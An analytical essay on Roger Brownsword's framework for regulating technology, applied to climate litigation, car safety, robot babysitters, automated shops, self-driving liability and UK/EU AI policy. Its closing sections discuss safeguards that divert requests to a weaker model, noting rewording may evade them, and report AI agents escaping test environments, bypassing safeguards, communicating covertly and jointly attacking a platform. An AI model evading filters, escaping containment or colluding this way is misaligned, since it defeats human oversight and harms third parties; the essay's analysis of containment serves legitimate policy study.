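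An association of older women complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Switzerland's climate policy. In April 2024 the Court ruled that the country's failure to deal properly with climate change had breached the right to respect for private life. In *Five conversations*, Brownsword prefers the majority's decision to the dissent but would have changed its reasoning. He distinguishes fundamental rights, which bind a community because it recognises them, from foundational rights, which bind everyone whether or not a community recognises them. He thinks the judges should have said that the right to private life depends on a foundational right to protection from serious climate harm, not that it includes such a right.

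Ideally, he says, such a court would refer the question to a body responsible for the commons. No adequate body exists, so he gives every court a "residual jurisdiction" to hear questions about foundational conditions, and arguably a duty to decide them. This fits poorly with his view, in the same article, that judges typically lack the mandate and resources to manage technological change. The ranking would also have given the Court little help with the details. It places a habitable climate above ordinary economic interests, but does not settle how fast Switzerland should cut its emissions or how much of the burden one small country should carry.

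### Who would look after the commons?

Britain has no standard procedure for reviewing a new technology. A committee may study it, as happened with IVF, or the law may first deal with it when an injured person sues. In 2019 Brownsword called for a national body to review new technologies first. It would check for harm to the commons, direct technologies towards the most urgent needs and help the public decide what kind of society it wants. His tentative model was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the British government had announced in 2017. He concedes that an agency fully suited to this work "might be an impossible dream".

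The commons also crosses borders, so Brownsword wants international oversight, possibly through new treaties and a new agency. The agency would need some independence from politicians who think short term, and it should have no other mission, because international bodies with several goals often put trade first. But superpowers can veto its proposals and rogue states can ignore them, and Brownsword accepts that even an ideal design will probably fail unless states support it. Protecting the commons, the responsibility he ranks highest, is therefore left to weaker institutions than the other two responsibilities, since national governments already balance interests and constitutional courts already protect fundamental values.

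### Seat belts and speed limiters

Two proposals for cars show how the scheme applies to an ordinary decision. The first is the American seat-belt interlock, which Congress rejected although officials expected it to save thousands of lives a year. Its supporters compared it to vaccines and to guards on factory machines. According to Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, historians of car safety whom Brownsword quotes, these comparisons confirmed opponents' fear that each safety measure would be used to justify the next. Mashaw and Harfst write that safety mattered to Congress, but "it did not always trump liberty".

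Brownsword's ranking is compatible with three answers to whether Congress was right. If thousands of deaths a year are a matter of the conditions for existence, Congress put a preference above the commons. If choosing one's own risks is part of agency, Congress may have defended the commons. If neither interest reaches that level, Congress was balancing legitimate interests and could reasonably have gone either way. Brownsword tells the story to show that people resist technical solutions, and does not assign it to a level.

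The second proposal was a European plan for automatic speed limits in all new cars, which *The Times* reported in March 2019. Brownsword took it as an example of technological management, since the devices would ensure that cars kept to the limit. Regulation 2019/2144, which the EU adopted that November, was much less strict. It required "intelligent speed assistance" in new models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024, but the system only alerts the driver or pushes back through the accelerator. Drivers must be able to go faster than the system suggests and to switch it off, although it comes on again the next time they start the car.

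By Brownsword's own definition, the EU did not adopt technological management, because drivers can still speed and the rule is still needed. In both cases a legislature considered controlling drivers by design and stopped short of it. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that hard measures may be more difficult to adopt after a public debate than to introduce in a supermarket car park. They also suggest that his condition of open debate could restrain regulators even when nobody can agree about the commons.

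### Can anyone specify the commons?

Brownsword argues that the commons should come first because people need to be alive and able to act, whatever they want. Anyone who values anything therefore has a reason to value the conditions that make life and action possible. He expects disagreement about what these conditions are, but not about their importance.

The argument works well for keeping the planet habitable. But my reasons to protect the conditions for my own agency aren't necessarily reasons to protect the conditions for yours. Brownsword fills this gap by saying that agents who reason impartially will see that everybody has a stake in those conditions. A dictator who lives comfortably while his subjects are under constant surveillance isn't reasoning impartially, and his own need for agency gives him no reason to do so.

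Agency is also less neutral than Brownsword suggests. He says that the commons favours no particular moral outlook, whether liberal or communitarian, but his list of agents' capacities begins with freely choosing one's own ends. He describes human life as an opportunity to be who one wants to be, and writes that "no other view of human potential and aspiration is plausible" in this century. Many religious and traditional communities hold another view. They may be wrong, but he would have to argue with them rather than just appeal to what all agents need.

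Brownsword's list of what existence requires includes whatever medical treatment is available to sick people. Every health service has to ration treatment, and if this need outranked all ordinary interests, health spending would crowd out almost everything else. He could avoid the problem by reading the commons narrowly, as the infrastructure no community could survive without. The ranking would then clearly settle cases such as nuclear war or ecological collapse, and would seldom apply to seat belts. On a broad reading, it applies to nearly every safety measure, but both sides of a dispute can usually claim that it protects their interests. He needs a threshold for when a measure "compromises" the commons, and the article doesn't provide one.

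### Efficient or human

*Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* (Brownsword, 2024) states the problem more generally. It traces people's dissatisfaction with law to three causes: law is a human enterprise, it relies on rules that people can break or misread, and modern communities disagree about what they want. Technology can deal with the first two by removing the humans and the rules. But governance becomes less human the more directly technology does this, and people are attached to human governance.

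Brownsword retells the golf cart story at greater length, setting it at a fictional club called Westways. Some members treat the penalty for driving on the greens as a fee, which weakens the moral pressure to be considerate. The club then installs cameras, but they miss parts of the course and unintentionally catch members cheating at golf. Joe, who watches the monitors, can also be bribed with a couple of beers to look away. Finally, the carts are redesigned in a way that keeps the greens safe, so members deserve no credit for protecting them.

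In *Law's Imperfect Governance*, Brownsword (2025) sees a danger that keeping imperfect law could lead to disorder, and that moving to governance by technology could lead to a loss of human agency. He advises any community considering the move to begin its impact assessment with the foundational conditions.

His account of those conditions has changed. In 2019 moral agency was a separate part of the commons. In the 2024 article and in *Five conversations*, the three parts are respect for the planet's limits, peaceful co-existence and human agency, which *Five conversations* describes as "purposive self-direction". Vallor's Athenians live in peace and could presumably still choose their friends and careers, so the newer list makes it harder to say what is wrong with their city. The 2024 article suggests an answer when it says that people who can only do the right thing are not acting as agents.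 But the same is true of a golfer in a modified cart or a passenger at an airport gate, and Brownsword thinks we might accept such measures for safety.

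## What does the framing say about AI and automated systems?

In Brownsword's scheme, AI can be a target of regulation, such as a robot that might injure a shopper, or a tool for regulating, such as a camera that recognises faces. The first role mostly raises questions about liability, and the second about the limits on technical measures.

Lawmakers have to decide who pays when a driverless car crashes, but the car also makes some rules unnecessary. Brownsword gives the example of the ban on using a phone while driving, which some drivers keep ignoring. A technocrat might disable phones in moving cars, but once cars drive themselves, the ban has no purpose because there is no driver to distract.

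AI used as a tool often falls at the soft end of Brownsword's soft-to-hard range. He writes that AI in policing and criminal justice may be simply "assistive and advisory". But *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public without consent. These all count as soft but can do serious damage, so the range is a poor guide to how harmful a measure is. Brownsword partly allows for this when he worries that data surveillance may slowly narrow the range of tolerable thought and behaviour.

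### The robot babysitter

Brownsword takes his main test case from John Frank Weaver's book *Robots Are People Too*. In a shopping mall in Fukuoka, Japan, a babysitting robot is watching a child responsibly, but the child runs out of the child-care area and trips an elderly woman. Should the parents be liable?

A coherentist would look to traditional ideas of fault, causation and corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to make good the loss. The answer depends on what a community thinks is fair, just and reasonable, and Brownsword expects communities to differ, as English and Japanese law do. English common law makes parents liable only for their own carelessness, and leaving a child with a competent carer is probably not careless. Under Japan's Civil Code, anyone who has a legal duty to supervise a young child, or who supervises in that person's place, must pay for the harm unless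 they can show that they did not neglect their duty. A Japanese coherentist would therefore ask whether the mall counts as a substitute supervisor when a robot watches the child.

A regulatory-instrumentalist would want the community to agree on a compensation scheme before a shop receives a licence to use robot babysitters and before parents may leave children with them. The parents' liability would then depend on the terms of the scheme. This would probably serve the injured woman better, since she would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but somebody has to foresee the product and write the scheme in time.

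A technocrat would try to make the collision impossible. Brownsword tentatively suggests an invisible fence to keep children inside the care zone, like those that contain supermarket trolleys and golf carts. The fence would restrain the child, not the robot, which was not at fault. A human babysitter behind a locked gate would raise the same issues, so the case is less specific to AI than it first seems. The fence would also need an override, because children would need to get out if the mall caught fire.

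### Shops without a till

The second test case in *Law 3.0* is the automated shop. In his 2019 article, Brownsword mentions Amazon Go shops, where cameras and sensors record what customers take and the company charges them when they leave. He points out that anyone who wants to shop there has to accept the technologically managed environment.

A coherentist would ask when the customer makes a contract. In an ordinary self-service shop, English law treats her as making an offer when she takes the goods to the till, but this shop has no till. An instrumentalist might ask whether customers need a new right to challenge a wrong charge. A technocrat would like the shop because it makes theft impossible. An alarm at the exit is a soft measure because a thief can still run, but Brownsword writes that in a fully managed shop people can't take goods away without having paid.

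Lucy quotes Brownsword's prediction that traditional contract doctrines are "being overtaken by the next generation of transactional technologies". This is probably too strong, because automation handles routine sales but disputes still need contract doctrine. For example, if a shop's sensors charge a customer for a sandwich that she put back on the shelf, she and the shop will disagree about what she bought, which is a question of contract law.

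### Who pays when a car drives itself?

Lucy also quotes Brownsword's view that litigation is the wrong way to decide who is liable for autonomous vehicles. Brownsword would have regulators decide this openly, after democratic discussion of which uses of robots to allow, encourage or prohibit. A court can't set up an insurance scheme, and if it looks for fault, it may find that nobody in the car was driving and that any mistake is in software the victim can't inspect.

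Britain has largely done what Brownsword recommends. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle who was at fault.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this scheme and adds an authorisation system. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. The safety principles must aim at a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". Parliament borrowed this traditional test of human conduct for a modern statute, which fits Ződi and Bódig's view that lawyers combine Law 1.0 and Law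 2.0 thinking. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

Lucy replies with a story in which courts stop waiting for legislatures to act. In some of his imaginary countries, judges first compare autonomous vehicles with animals, whose keepers can be liable without fault. Over about a decade they develop a general no-fault principle, which they claim was in the law all along. They base it on the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's idea that people who take risks for their own benefit must live with the outcomes. Other countries follow Brownsword, and for two decades their courts refuse to address the problem. But their legislatures are as prone to deadlock as today's, so the judges eventually relent and import the no-fault principle.

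The story shows that Brownsword's division of labour depends on a legislature that acts, but not that judges would do the job well. A no-fault principle is of little use to a victim if the defendant has no money, and only legislation can make insurance compulsory. English judges have also been reluctant to adopt such a principle. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), Lord Goff thought Parliament better placed than the courts to impose strict liability for high-risk operations. Parliament did act on cars, although nine years will have passed between the first Act and the planned full implementation of the second. Lucy's point is stronger for other kinds of AI, where Britain has no equivalent scheme.

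### Keeping a human in the loop

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but people can usually still ask a human to intervene.

Brownsword's work gives several reasons to doubt how much protection a human in the loop provides. An official who approves a machine's recommendations all day can become as mechanical as the internet users who click "agree", and the human review is then a formality. The human may also be open to bribes, like Joe, the watchman at the golf club. If human weakness is one reason for automating a decision, adding a human brings some of that weakness back. His ranking also lets each community decide whether it prefers human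 officials, so a right to a human decision would bind every community only if it protected something in the commons.

European judges have faced the first problem. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated a score and that a bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The test in British law is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement", but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also permits many more decisions that have none, provided that people can contest them. Under both tests, the formal presence of a human does not settle whether a decision is automated, but it is still hard to tell from outside whether an official was really thinking. The Joint Committee on Human Rights lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections.

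### The EU and the UK

Beyleveld and Brownsword (2025), in *AI and governance*, compare two ways of regulating AI. The EU's AI Act is relatively precautionary and sorts uses of AI by risk. The UK's "pro-innovation" approach relies on more flexible principles set out in soft law, meaning guidance without the force of statute. Both aim for an "ecosystem of trust", and the EU also insists that AI should be human-centric. Beyleveld and Brownsword expect politics to set the basic framework, law to check it against the community's fundamental values, and bioethics to explain what trust and human-centricity should mean. They add that this is possible only where conditions allow for governance.

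Both approaches are Law 2.0, but the AI Act also leads into Law 3.0 because it requires providers of high-risk systems to look for a technical solution first, eliminating or reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Choosing Law 2.0 therefore does not guarantee a quick answer, even after the legislature has passed the law.

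British institutions have used several ways of thinking at once. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, begins close to Law 1.0. It considers how existing law would deal with causation, the mental element of offences, and systems whose outputs nobody can explain, and concludes that some issues may need reform and others may not. It also warns that legal uncertainty makes insurance harder to get, which can stop projects and leave victims without help. This is an instrumentalist reason to care about coherent doctrine, and it suggests that instrumentalist and doctrinal thinking are less opposed than Brownsword implies.

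Brownsword also considers giving AI systems legal personality, which he calls potentially radical. Although the idea has radical consequences, the reasoning is traditional, because companies are already legal persons and a lawyer could try to fit AI into the same category. He cites research on whether existing company structures could host autonomous systems as an example of this reasoning.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose specialist adviser Karen Yeung once edited a handbook with Brownsword, is much more critical of existing law, which it calls "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but nobody coordinates their work. Developers can also pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. The committee wants an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous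 uses. These proposals are Law 2.0, but the ban and the emphasis on rights are closer to Brownsword's ranking than to a simple balance of interests.

The government has been less decisive. In early October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that it was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the risk of losing control of AI (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very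 broad discretion to inspect companies anywhere in the world.

On 6 December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI, the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he also opposed a legal duty to test these models independently before release. He feared companies would withhold their models from Britain, and said no country could pass such a law alone. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees and argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

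Reynolds objects that the law would not work, which is a Law 2.0 reason for rejecting Law 2.0. If frontier AI threatens human existence, Brownsword's ranking puts protection before economic growth. That does not refute Reynolds, because officials also fear that a new regulator could end the early access to American models that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to look for dangers. Reynolds may have identified a case for Beyleveld and Brownsword's proviso, because a country that depends on foreign developers may lack the conditions for governing them. That would strengthen Brownsword's argument for international oversight. In the meantime, companies still regulate their models by deciding what they will do.

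### When a weaker model answers

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a powerful model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Two months earlier, it had restricted a model of the same class because that model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that the new model came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

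This measure is difficult to place between soft and hard. It looks like technological management because it removes an option rather than warning users or reporting them. A person whose request triggers the safeguard can't get the stronger model's answer. But the user can still ask, still gets an answer and may be able to reword the request so that the safeguard misses it. If rewording works, the measure only makes misuse more difficult, like a geo-fence that a determined hobbyist can remove. The measure is designed to be hard, but how hard it is in practice depends on how often it fails.

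Brownsword's ban on damaging the commons, one of his eight conditions, is fairly easy to meet because the safeguard protects people from cyberattacks. The condition that it go no further than the equivalent rule is harder to meet. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool if the supplier intends it for a crime or believes that a crime is likely. The offence depends on a person's state of mind, but a filter relies mostly on the words of the request. A security engineer testing her own network may word her request much as a criminal would, and if the filter diverts both, it restricts her more than the rule would.

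To satisfy the ban on tricks, the company would have to tell users when the weaker model is answering. Otherwise the engineer might rely on a poor answer, believing it was the best available. She would also need somebody to complain to if the filter kept misclassifying her work. Public scrutiny is harder to arrange, because publishing exactly how a filter works could help people get round it. A regulator or independent tester could examine the filter confidentially, but Brownsword's condition of open debate would then apply only to the general policy. The framing is useful here because most people would discuss such a safeguard as a product feature, whereas under Brownsword's conditions it is an exercise of power that the company should justify.

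### Systems that look for a way round

The framing is less helpful when the technical measure has to contain the AI system itself. Unlike a supermarket trolley in a fenced car park, some AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do something like search for a gap in the fence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

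In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The isolation was meant to be a hard measure, but it did not stop the agents from communicating.

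Whether a measure is hard therefore depends on both its design and the abilities of whatever it constrains. People get round technical measures too, but a designer has a fair idea of what a golfer can do to a golf cart. The designer of a test environment may not know what a new AI model can do, since the test is often meant to find that out. A limit that holds for one model may fail for the next, so regulators can't classify a measure once and rely on that classification.

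Brownsword distinguishes soft measures from hard ones, but his distinction between measures outside and inside whoever or whatever is being regulated is more useful here. He was thinking of people, and of a future in which devices move from the wrist into the body. For AI, a sealed test environment is an external measure, and training a model to stay within its instructions is an internal one. Internal measures are more alarming when applied to people, because they could bypass a person's own judgement, but AI developers have good reason to want both kinds in case the external barrier fails.

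But an internal measure may work more like a norm than a physical barrier. A model can receive an instruction to stay inside the test environment, produce reasoning about it and still act against it. The distinction between normative and non-normative measures is therefore not the same as the distinction between people and machines. That doesn't make the model legally responsible, and somebody still has to answer for the damage. The Commons committee lists enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment, and liability among the gaps in British law. All of these would be rules for the people and companies that build and run the systems.
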